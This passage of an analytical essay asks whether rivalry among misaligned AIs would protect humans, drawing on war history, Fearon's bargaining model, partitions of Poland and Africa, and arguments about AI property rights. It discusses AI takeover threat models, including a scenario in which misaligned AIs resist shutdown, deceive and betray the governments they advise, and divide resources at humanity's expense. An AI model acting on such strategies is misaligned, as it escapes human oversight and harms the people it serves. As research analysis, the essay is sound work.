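During the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, armies fought across the Holy Roman Empire, which included most of modern Germany. Few rulers could afford to feed their large armies, so the armies took what they needed from people living nearby. Albrecht von Wallenstein, the emperor's leading general, made towns pay regular "contributions", and soldiers could plunder or burn towns that refused.

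An army of 40,000 might travel with another 40,000 servants, traders and family members. If each person ate a kilogram of bread a day, they would need 80 tonnes a day. A village of 500 people eating the same amount would need about 180 tonnes a year, so the army and its followers could eat the village's annual supply in a little over two days. The army would also have thousands of horses to feed.

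Staying neutral gave little protection in the Thirty Years' War. Brandenburg, in northeastern Germany, tried to keep out of the war, but both Swedish and imperial troops lived off its people.

Historians disagree about how many people died. In 1940, the German historian Günther Franz estimated that the Empire had lost about 40 percent of its rural population and a third of its townspeople. S. H. Steinberg later argued that the total population had hardly changed, since many of those missing from the records had moved. Most recent estimates put the loss between 15 and 35 percent. Soldiers directly killed only a small share of those who died. Plague killed far more, and armies and refugees helped spread it among people already short of food.

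The Thirty Years' War is a serious problem for the idea that fighting each other would keep AIs from harming humans. Its armies were heavily occupied with each other for three decades. Farmers suffered because the war lasted so long and because each army had a reason to strip an area before its enemy arrived.

AIs at war might requisition electricity, chips, vehicles and human labor in the same way. Wallenstein had some reason to keep farmers alive, because he needed the next year's harvest. An AI that took over a power plant and ran it with robots would have no such reason to look after the people who had been using its electricity.

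### When food, water and medicine run out

War can also kill people who never meet a soldier. Researchers call these deaths *indirect*, as opposed to *direct* deaths from violence. They usually estimate the total by comparing how many people died with how many would have died in peacetime.

The best-known example is the war that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1998. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, surveyed households and estimated that 5.4 million more people had died by April 2007 than would have without the war. Violence caused less than a tenth of these deaths. Most were from conditions such as malaria, diarrhea, pneumonia and malnutrition.

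The estimate depends heavily on what Congo would have been like in peacetime. The aid workers assumed 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people a month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, thought 2 was more realistic because Congo had been unusually poor before the war. To see how much this matters, suppose that 60 million people die at a rate of 2.2 per 1,000 a month for six years:

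| Peacetime deaths per 1,000 a month | Extra deaths due to the war |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 million |
| 2.0 | 0.9 million |

A small change in the assumed peacetime death rate lowers the estimate by more than two million deaths. Two Belgian demographers estimated far fewer still, about 200,000 for the years up to 2004. Nobody knows exactly how many people the war killed, but most accounts attribute a large part of the deaths to hunger and disease.

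The Gulf War is a closer match for a fight over electricity. American-led bombing in 1991 knocked out nearly all of Iraq's power supply, so water pumps and sewage plants stopped working. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated that the war killed about 3,500 civilians directly and that another 111,000 people died from its effects on health. The second number is much less certain, because trade sanctions and uprisings also disrupted the country, and later research found that a major survey of Iraqi child deaths was unreliable. But even if the true number was only a tenth as high, losing power and clean water would still have killed about three times as many civilians as the fighting did.

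These bombs were accurate by the standards of the time, and many hit their targets, but accuracy does little to protect people who depend on what is bombed.

### How a fight among AIs could injure people

An AI's data centers may share a power grid with hospitals, water pumps and refrigerated warehouses. Cutting off the grid would be an obvious way to weaken the AI, but it would also harm everyone else who uses the grid. The same is true of attacking the communication networks that carry bank payments and delivery orders, or the ports that handle both chips and grain.

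AIs could also use weapons that kill people but do little to machines. Human armies have some reason to avoid poisoning the air, because their own soldiers have to breathe it. An AI wouldn't have this reason, although it might avoid making smoke that blocked its solar panels. A deadly virus could cripple a rival that still needed human engineers, though not one that ran entirely on robots, so people might become targets because they were useful to an AI.

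Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs to one even though a long, undecided war could make humanity a "civilian casualty". In their example, each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, so humans have about a 10 percent chance of doing well under a single AI ruler. If humans had a 30 percent chance with many AIs and no long war, and no chance with a long war, many AIs would be the better choice as long as the risk of such a war was below two in three. If their chance without a long war were only 15 percent, the risk would have to be below one in three.

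A long war would also keep the AIs distracted. Plaice would probably have benefited from a longer war in the North Sea, but people run out of food and water. The world typically stores enough grain for three or four months, and a city without working pumps can run out of clean water within days.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, a few individuals, or an AI. It illustrates each with a story, but none of the stories is about independent AIs at war with each other.

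The closest story begins with governments that promote drone combat as a way to save soldiers' lives. Countries program their drones to retaliate automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines. One small violation sets off a response that crosses another line, and leaders are afraid to look weak by backing down. The drones keep fighting even as the people who sent them die, until almost nobody is left. In another story, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a virus after vaccinating its employees. It hopes to trade the vaccine for their safety, but the bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

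These stories show how a war could get out of control, but not how likely that is. The drones in the first story serve governments, so that story only partly matches a conflict among AIs with their own goals. But it describes a war that people expected to be safer because machines would do the fighting.

Critch and Tsimerman classify deaths by intent, which makes crossfire deaths harder to identify. They count all the deaths as intentional if someone sets out to kill a few people and ends up killing everyone. If one AI attacked another's power supply without meaning to kill anyone, and billions died, those deaths would presumably count as unintentional. Bystanders die in both cases, but the deaths would fall into different categories.

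### Could AIs fight without hurting us?

AIs might do most of their fighting in software. They could try to steal each other's computing power, corrupt each other's data or change each other's goals, none of which requires explosions. An AI might even prefer to fight this way, because it could then use its rival's data centers instead of rebuilding them.

Software attacks can still reach bystanders. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya through Ukrainian tax software. It spread to companies worldwide, including the shipping company Maersk, and disrupted some American hospitals. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, though the attack was far less deadly than bombing a city. A conflict between AI systems that stayed in software could well spare most people. It would be much more dangerous if it shut down power grids for months, or if the losing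 AI could turn to physical weapons.

Fighting in space would be safer for people if AIs no longer had anything valuable on Earth. Until then, an AI trying to beat a rival's space fleet would have good reason to attack the launch sites and factories that supplied it. A space war could also bring new weapons, such as rocks steered into Earth. A rock 100 meters across that hit at 20 kilometers per second would release as much energy as about 75 million tonnes of TNT, more than any bomb ever tested.

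Third, AIs might avoid damaging infrastructure because they need it themselves. Armies often try to capture bridges intact, and two AIs on the same power grid might both leave it alone. This restraint would be strongest early on, before either had its own power supply.

But an AI that expects to lose a power plant has a reason to destroy it. Suppose that holding the plant after the war is worth 10 to either AI, and that its rival holding it is worth −10. An AI with a 70 percent chance of ending up with the plant gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average if the plant is left standing. Its rival loses 4 on average, so it would do better to blow the plant up. Whichever side is less likely to end up with a resource has this incentive, unless it still needs the resource to keep fighting.

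Even if the AIs kept every power plant running through a war, they might send all the electricity to data centers and leave none for people.

Two AIs could agree not to attack the grid, as the armies in Korea agreed to stay out of the demilitarized zone between them. That would protect people from one of the worst effects of a war. But AIs that could make and keep such an agreement might also be able to agree on how to divide the electricity, including the part people use.

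## Whether rival AIs would fight or agree on a division

If rival AIs agreed on how to divide the electricity, humans would lose whatever protection the AIs' fighting gave them. But rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both sides, and political scientists have a fairly good explanation for this.

### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that wars are wasteful. Whatever the result, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand without fighting.

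Suppose that two AIs, A and B, both want the same 100 units of electricity. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. On average, war gives A 60 − 10 = 50 units and B 40 − 10 = 30. A should therefore prefer any deal that gives it more than 50 units, and B should prefer any deal that gives it more than 30, which leaves A with less than 70. The divisions that give A between 50 and 70 units, which both sides prefer to war, are called the *bargaining range*.

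In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and war would do *a* units of damage to A and *b* to B, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, so its width is the total damage. If more destructive weapons raised the damage to 25 units per side, the range would run from 35 to 85. AIs that could do each other great damage would therefore have more room to agree.

A deal doesn't necessarily end the rivalry. If A raised its chance of winning to 70 percent, the range would shift to between 60 and 80, so both AIs have a reason to keep building weapons they may never use. The buildup would occupy some of their effort, but it would also make them want more electricity and metal, including what humans have.

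Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble. If two AIs each value a share of the electricity by its square, half is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. If each would also lose a tenth of the full value by fighting, A won't accept less than 71 units and B won't accept less than 55, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds that training could make AIs spiteful. If developers select the AIs that do best relative to their opponents, an AI can gain by harming itself when that harms its opponent more. Clifton thinks AIs that see no downside to conflict are unlikely, but milder spite would still narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept.

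Even two AIs that dislike gambling might fight, for any of three reasons Fearon identifies: they have hidden information, they can't trust each other's promises, or they want something they can't divide.

### Hidden information

Two AIs might fail to agree on a division because they disagree about who would win a war. If A and B each think they have a 65 percent chance of winning all 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, both expect to get 55 units from a war. No division of the 100 units can give both that much.

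Rival AIs that disagree about who would win a fight could compare what they know. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a secret weapon could make it useless. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced that it was stronger than Russia thought, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked.

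Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks hidden information would be an especially serious problem between AIs and humans. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there have been no wars between AIs and humans to learn from. Many people may also assume that AIs could never be more than obedient tools. People who therefore put humanity's chance of winning at 100 percent will see no reason to bargain.

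Goldstein applies the model only to AIs about as powerful as humanity. If AIs were much stronger, a bargaining range would still exist, but humans would get very little from any deal within it. In a dispute over 100 units, an AI that had a 99 percent chance of beating us and would lose 0.1 units to the fighting itself would refuse any deal that left us more than 1.1 units.

Two AIs would probably understand each other better than either understood humans, since they would think at similar speeds and might analyze evidence in similar ways. They might also be able to inspect each other's inner workings. In Clifton's example, each AI makes a copy of itself, the copies inspect one another, and they send back only the information needed to reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies a related arrangement, in which one side reveals its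 secrets only if the other commits to a particular agreement. Under that arrangement, Japan could have shown Russia its plans once Russia had committed not to use them.

Agreeing on a division depends on AIs being able to read each other's minds and tell a real copy from a fake. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares reading another AI's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä suggests that AIs could be worse than people at showing that they are honest, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living in groups, while AIs trained separately might have little in common. Having a much bigger brain may not be enough to understand another mind. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but Leskelä notes that after years of trying they still understood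 little of how the neurons work together.

Leskelä expects the problem to shrink over time, as AIs redesign themselves to be easier to understand. Clifton warns that early AIs might be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect their opponents or build more trustworthy successors. A war between AIs therefore seems most likely early on, when they would also depend most on power plants and factories that people use.

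### Promises that the other side can't trust

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce without a sheriff to enforce it.

Surprise attacks could have the same effect on A and B. If A would win 75 percent of the time by attacking first but only 45 percent if B attacked first, A could expect 65 units from a surprise attack and B could expect 45. Both would prefer peace only if they had at least 110 units to divide. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare between countries, and that smaller ones matter mainly because they narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept. An AI that could disable its rival's computers in seconds might gain an unusually large advantage by attacking first.

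A growing opponent can also be hard to trust. Suppose that A and B have 100 units to divide every year for ten years. If they fight, each loses 10 units once, and the winner takes everything from then on. B has a 40 percent chance of winning now but only 10 percent from next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 units. If it waits, A might give it all 100 units this year, but could then give it only what it would expect from a later war, 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80, for a total of 180. B therefore attacks, although both would do better if A got 600 units and B got 400 over the ten years. A would promise to keep to that division, but B knows A will have no reason to once A is stronger.

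In this example, B fears the kind of peace it will have to accept, not an attack by A. Fearon thinks a similar worry about Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914.

AIs could have trouble trusting a deal more often than countries do, because one breakthrough might change their odds of winning a conflict within weeks. If two rival AIs doubled their strength at the same time, their chances against each other would stay the same. Humans don't improve nearly as fast, so Goldstein expects them to have much more trouble trusting a deal with AIs than AIs would have with each other. Even a compromise could shift power, since an AI that agreed to let humans keep an off-switch would become weaker.

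Chip factories are also hard to divide because whoever gets one becomes stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Fearon points out that rivals can avoid this problem if they can trade in steps small enough that no single step greatly changes either side's chances of winning a war. AIs could do this more easily with chips than with a whole factory.

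Goldstein also thinks AIs and humans would struggle to limit a war once it began. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose, but AIs may have no equivalent of cities or civilians. Two AIs could agree to spare each other's data centers, but this might limit their war without protecting hospitals or other places people need.

### Prizes they can't divide and demands that don't fit

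Two rivals might want something that only one of them can have. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the immediate dispute was over which prince would become king of Spain. But Fearon thinks rivals can usually reach a deal anyway. They can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to allocate construction contracts.

Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem with indivisible prizes is trust. If A and B roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting, and A wins on any number up to six, both avoid the damage of a war. But if A loses the roll, it can still start one. AIs that could bind themselves to accept the result would avoid this problem, and AIs could divide most electricity, chips and land anyway. Indivisibility is therefore probably the least important of Fearon's three causes of war for AIs.

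Clifton adds another cause of conflict, which could become worse as AIs got better at keeping promises. If A commits itself never to accept less than 65 units, and B never to accept less than 40, each demand fits inside the original bargaining range, but together they add up to 105, more than there is to divide. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might change its own goals to bargain or threaten more effectively. Two AIs that both did this could lock themselves into a war neither originally wanted.

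Rival AIs could agree in advance on what to do if their demands clashed. For example, they might commit to a second round of bargaining. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses a fallback that would leave each AI no worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands.

None of this lets anyone predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

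### Merging instead of fighting

Unlike two countries, two AIs may be able to build a single AI that replaces them both. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to companies choosing between trading and merging. Two companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and guess what the other is hiding. Merging avoids some of this, but the merged company's employees still have their own interests. Two AIs could build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, and then give it everything they owned. They would need to check it only while they were building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying what an existing AI is running.

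Merging could also help AIs use resources better. Suppose a desert is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and a mine is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If they split both in half, each AI gets 2. A merged AI that weighted their goals equally would use the desert for A's goal and the mine for B's, so each goal would gain 3. A and B could get the same result by trading, but each would have a reason to lie about what it wanted.

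Dai suggests that a society of AIs might merge until only one was left, which would turn a multipolar outcome into a unipolar one without a war. AIs that couldn't merge might rewrite their own goals to match, but they might need a trusted outsider to check the changes. Dai thinks this process could stop with two AIs, because no outsider would be left to check them.

Humans would have trouble joining a deal among AIs to divide resources. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that people couldn't design a trustworthy successor AI or recognize a design that would cheat them. An AI could help us, but it would have little reason to give us a share unless it cared about us.

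Even AIs that did care about us might find it harder to join deals with other AIs. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post, Dai points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it would have trouble merging with one that doesn't. Dai also thinks that merged AIs would not need laws to keep peace among themselves.

If AIs can't merge or read each other's minds, they might build a far more powerful computer system just to check their promises. Leskelä suggests that several AIs could watch one another build it, so that none could secretly bias it. The system would use a lot of computing power, so building it would make sense only if the deals it made possible were worth more than the computing power it used.

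### The strong talk to each other more

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could gang up on humans because the strong usually talk to each other more often than to the weak, and understand each other better. It also accepts two more complicated possibilities, that AIs might read each other's code or reason so similarly that they could coordinate without talking.

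It asks the reader to imagine belonging to a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonize. The nations hate each other much more than they hate you. You know where the valuable minerals are, so you offer to help one nation cheat the other in return for protection. That nation takes your offer seriously. But before your next meeting, it meets its rival several times to discuss borders, trade and other matters that have nothing to do with you. To win a concession, it hints at your offer. The rival guesses what you are planning and makes a better offer, and the two nations end up cheating you instead.

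Even if the nations find it hard to agree, they can meet many times. If each meeting has an independent 10 percent chance of producing a deal better than yours, there is an 88 percent chance that 20 meetings will produce at least one. AIs could exchange thousands of proposals while a human government prepared its reply.

One objection is that AIs' ability to coordinate will grow gradually. Today's AIs can't merge, and their goals aren't written in a form that anyone could average. If AIs slowly began to act as a bloc, people might notice and respond before the AIs became very good at it. When AIs take over most important decisions, they may be only a little better at coordinating than we are.

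This is a good reason to doubt that AIs will suddenly merge into one. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they could make the kind of deal in the story, because European governments didn't need superhuman abilities to divide other people's land using letters, ambassadors and maps.

### How a weak third party can make a deal easier

Rivals that can't agree on how to share one thing may agree if they take something else from a third party. Suppose A and B both want a chip factory worth 30 units, which they can't divide. If they fight, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and loses 10 units either way, so each expects 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. If A gets the factory without a war, B gets nothing, so B prefers to fight.

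Now suppose humans own power plants worth 20 units and are too weak to defend them. A and B can agree that A takes the factory and B takes the plants. If A and B fought, the winner could take both, so each would expect 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15 units. The deal gives A 30 and B 20, so both prefer it to war. Using human property also lets A avoid giving B some of its own resources, which would make A weaker and B stronger.

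Having more to divide doesn't always help the AIs reach agreement. If A and B each think they have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over 100 units, and each would lose the original 10 units by fighting, each expects 50 units from war, so an even split is just enough for both. If they add 20 units that belong to humans, each expects 0.6 × 120 − 10 = 62 units from war, but an even split gives each only 60. The human property is therefore most useful when the AIs agree on their relative strength but need a way to compensate each other.

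### Poland and Africa

A *partition* is an agreement among strong rivals to divide what belongs to a weaker party. The best-known examples are the partitions of Poland. Prussia, Austria and Russia carried out the first in 1772, only nine years after the Seven Years' War, in which Prussia had fought the other two.

By 1772, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was threatening to intervene to stop it from expanding toward the Danube. Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, didn't want to be drawn into a war with Austria. He proposed that Russia take land from Poland instead, and that Austria and Prussia also take some. The three signed treaties on August 5, 1772. Poland lost almost a third of its territory, and its parliament, under pressure from foreign troops, approved the loss the following year.

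| Land taken from Poland (square kilometers, rounded) | 1772 | 1793 | 1795 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 90,000 | 250,000 | 120,000 |
| Prussia | 40,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Austria | 80,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Prussia took the smallest area in 1772, but that land connected two parts of its kingdom and gave it control of most of Poland's sea trade. In 1790 it signed a defensive alliance with Poland. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and it took more Polish land the next year. Austria, busy fighting France, got no land that year. In 1795, all three divided what was left, and Poland didn't become independent again until 1918.

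Fearon's model helps explain why rivals might divide a third party's land, as Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland's. None of the three had to give up its own land, and if they all gained, each had less reason to fear that another would become much stronger. Fearon notes that, for this reason, when a state gained territory, its rivals expected it to allow them "compensating gains", and that it sometimes did. The three could also divide Poland without becoming friends. Prussia and Austria went to war over Bavaria in 1778 but kept their Polish land.

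The division of Africa involved more countries. Fourteen governments, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. They agreed to allow free trade in the Congo Basin and to require any power claiming new land on the African coast to notify the others and establish some authority there. Africa's borders came mainly from later treaties, many of them between two powers. In an 1890 treaty, for example, Germany gave up its claims in Zanzibar, and Britain gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland.

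Britain and France came close to fighting in 1898, when their expeditions met at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and both claimed the area. France backed down, and in March 1899 the two governments agreed on a boundary between the Nile and Congo basins. By 1914, European countries controlled about 90 percent of Africa, with Ethiopia and Liberia the main exceptions.

Rivalry between the European powers didn't stop them from dividing Africa, and Africans suffered both under the division and when the powers later fought each other. Forced labor in King Leopold II's Congo, and the hunger and disease it brought, probably killed millions. During the First World War, roughly 100,000 African porters died in the East African campaign alone.

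Attempts to divide a weaker country can fail. Russia and Japan negotiated over Korea and Manchuria before they went to war in 1904. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland again in 1939, but Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later. Neither failure saved the weaker country. Japan annexed Korea in 1910, and almost 6 million Polish citizens died in the Second World War.

These cases show that rivals can agree at someone else's expense without reading each other's minds or merging. They don't show how often rivals manage it, because we remember successful partitions better than the ones that governments discussed and dropped. The weaker party might also fare worse under AIs than it did in these cases, because the empires, like Wallenstein, needed living people to farm, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and AIs with enough robots would not.

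### Three AIs divide the universe

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a scenario in which AIs make a deal that leaves humans with Earth. It changes two of the main assumptions in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same forecasting group. In the new scenario, several American companies are close behind the leader, and a misaligned AI resists when people decide to shut it down.

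Three AIs do the bargaining. Agent-4 comes from the leading American company but ends up working for more than a dozen other governments. Deep-2 belongs to China's leading AI company and has great influence over the Chinese government. Both are misaligned. Elara-3, from a rival American company, is aligned and advises the United States.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 already trust each other somewhat. They first cooperated through something like a corporate merger, with many copies of both AIs working together throughout the Chinese company. Neither could seize power alone, so each kept gaining from the partnership.

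By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control many weapons, including some biological ones, but they think they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. They could wait and grow stronger, but the United States has far more computing power, so Elara-3 would soon surpass them. An Iranian drone swarm then attacks an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a war big enough to give them a real chance of taking over.

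They contact Elara-3 and propose a division. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it wants to avoid the deaths and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. The three agree on these terms:

| AI | Share of space |
|---|---|
| Deep-2 | 50% |
| Agent-4 | 25% |
| Elara-3, for the United States and its allies | 25% |

Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a much stronger government.

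The division is surprisingly generous to the weaker side. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75 percent of the universe, although in Fearon's model two AIs with a 10 percent chance of winning should accept anything above 10 percent. If Elara-3 would win the other 90 percent of the time, it should accept the remaining 25 percent only if it thinks the deaths and the risk of war are at least as bad as losing 65 percent of the universe. This may be reasonable for an AI that cares about people, but it also means that Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain by threatening people, while Elara-3 has nothing similar to threaten in return.

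The AIs don't trust each other to keep the deal, especially since Elara-3 could become much more powerful. They design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and plan to run Consensus-1 on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough suitable chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the computing power used for AI, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips and search for hidden data centers. The economy suffers badly, but the agreement holds. The first new chips arrive by spring, and the data centers gradually come back online.

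Most people know only about a treaty to limit AI weapons and development. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep it from the governments they advise. Chinese leaders believe Deep-2 is on their side and realize too late that it has betrayed them. Decades later, Elara-3 helps overthrow them, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

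The main writer of the AI Futures Project scenario thinks the deal could also collapse into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague who helped shape the story, finds it a bit too fast and optimistic. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won.

Humans keep Earth because Elara-3 wants it for them and the other two AIs care little about it. Without Elara-3, humans would have to hope that Agent-4 and Deep-2 left Earth alone because they didn't need it. They might not need it once both could build whatever they wanted in space, but in 2027 their chips, power plants and rockets are all still on Earth.

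## Whether rules among AIs would protect human property

AIs that agreed on how to divide resources would still need rules about who owns what, how to trade it and what happens to thieves. If the same rules covered humans, people might keep their property even if no AI cared about them.

### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want cheap goods, a use for their skills and little risk that anyone would rob or kill them. They probably wouldn't look up how the country's people answer surveys about values. If they were retiring, they would care less about using their skills but just as much about their safety.

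Hanson thinks humans will be like retirees once robots are far more capable than people. They would have little to sell, but they could live on their savings if the robots kept peace with humans under the same law that kept peace among robots. An economy run by robots would be so rich that even modest savings should buy a comfortable life.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson adds that working adults could kill all the retirees today and take what they own. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, not because they are kind. Anyone who starts one "grabby" revolution also makes the next one easier and could become its target.

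Retirees are a doubtful comparison, though, because most workers love their parents and hope to retire themselves. Katja Grace similarly argues in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that the safety of old people is poor evidence for the power of law, since compassion would also explain it. She suggests looking instead at people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression is that law usually gives even them some protection, but she hadn't studied this closely.

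In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects misaligned AIs to seek independence early on. They would either escape from their developers' computers or ask for rights such as owning property and making contracts. AIs that got these rights would start out under present law, which already recognizes human owners. The law might then change slowly, and people could keep much of their wealth in shares and land even after losing most of their power. A strong AI could try to overturn the system, but it would risk a war when it could get rich peacefully.

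### The danger of making an exception

AIs could have excellent laws against robbing each other that still let them rob humans. Their laws would protect human property only if allowing AIs to rob humans would also endanger the AIs themselves.

Grace explains how rules among AIs might protect human property. Law works because a very large group commits to siding with the victim whenever someone tries to dominate someone else. To rob a minority safely, a conspirator has to get most of the group to change sides at once, and anyone he approaches could report him. If the conspiracy succeeds, its members belong to a smaller group that has just shown it will rob its weakest members, so many of them should expect to be robbed next.

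How strong would this fear have to be? Suppose that ten equally rich AIs own 90 percent of everything and humans own the other 10. If the AIs take the human share and split it, each goes from 9 percent to 10. But if the robbery also gives each AI an extra 10 percent chance of losing everything later, it can expect only 0.9 × 10 = 9 percent, so it has gained nothing. With equally rich AIs, robbing humans stops being worthwhile when the extra risk is as large as the human share of all wealth:

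| Human share of wealth | What each AI has before | What each AI has after | Extra risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Fear of being next therefore protects humans best when they own very little. At the moment they own nearly everything.

Robbing humans could also leave AIs no better off if it makes them work and invest less because they no longer trust that they can keep what they earn. If humans own 10 percent of the world's wealth, a 10 percent drop in the total would cancel the AIs' gain from taking all of it.

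In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi of Mechanize writes that the drop could be enormous. His example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. In a podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone, so the example doesn't show what happens when one group is robbed and the rest are spared.

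His other example is closer. Property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. Alaska's wealth is less than 1 percent of the national total, so by the calculation above even a small loss of confidence would make the theft a bad deal. Other Americans also have friends in Alaska, which may be another reason they don't take it.

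If AIs took human property, they might have a special reason to worry about losing their own next, since newer models keep replacing older ones. Assadi imagines three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, objects that the AIs could rob only those who do no useful work. That would include humans but not the A models, which still do some work, so the others have a reason to keep them. Assadi answers that the A models will one day be useless too, and will still own whatever they have saved. If the AIs have already established that they may rob anyone who doesn't work, they could then rob the A models as well.

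Mixed ownership would also make it awkward to leave human property unprotected. Suppose people and AIs each own half the shares in a power company. If an AI seized the human half, the company's lenders and suppliers would be frightened, and the AI shareholders would lose money. Grace similarly thinks humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, because it would be harder to say whom the exception covered.

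### Why AIs might not worry

The division between humans and AIs could easily be the clearest one in society. Grace warns that a clear division makes a robbery easier in two ways. Each AI can guess that the others will join in, so nobody has to organize a risky conspiracy. The robbery also looks like a special case afterward, because no other division is as obvious. If robbing humans raised each AI's own risk by only 0.1 percent, the ten AIs in the example would gain from it whenever humans owned more than 0.1 percent of everything.

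The strongest AIs would have the least to fear from robbing humans. Filan describes an economy in which the best AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker ones do 40 percent, and humans do none. Assadi thinks the best AIs would still hesitate to rob humans, because the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan replies that the best AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors can't do.

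Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centers, which would leave nothing to capture. Assadi also answers that some simple, repetitive jobs might always suit small models, so the best AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. Both answers are plausible, but the threat and the jobs would protect weaker AIs better than they would protect people. A strike by the weaker AIs over the treatment of humans would help humans only if those AIs couldn't get a separate promise of safety for themselves.

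AIs might be able to agree on rules that protect their own property but not humans' if they can inspect each other's minds or build a trusted enforcer, since they would then not need to judge one another by how they treated humans. Assadi doubts that either method will be reliable enough to make that precedent irrelevant.

A law-abiding majority may not be enough either. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying to rob humans, even if it would be a mistake. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI tries is 39 percent with 100 AIs and 92 percent with 500. Once one has succeeded, the others have less reason to hold back, because the robbery has already damaged confidence. Assadi agrees that this is a concern, but thinks the AIs might police one another to prevent it.

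AIs could also take human property without breaking any rule. Suppose that houses and farmland return 3 percent a year to their human owners and data centers return 20 percent to AIs. A yearly tax of 10 percent on all property would apply to everyone equally, and the AIs would still grow 10 percent richer each year. But people would have to sell about 7 percent of their land each year to pay the tax, and would lose half of it within ten years. No AI would need to fear that the tax set a precedent for taking its own property. People could protect their wealth by buying shares in data centers, but they would still need somewhere to live and grow food.

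### Hens and mice

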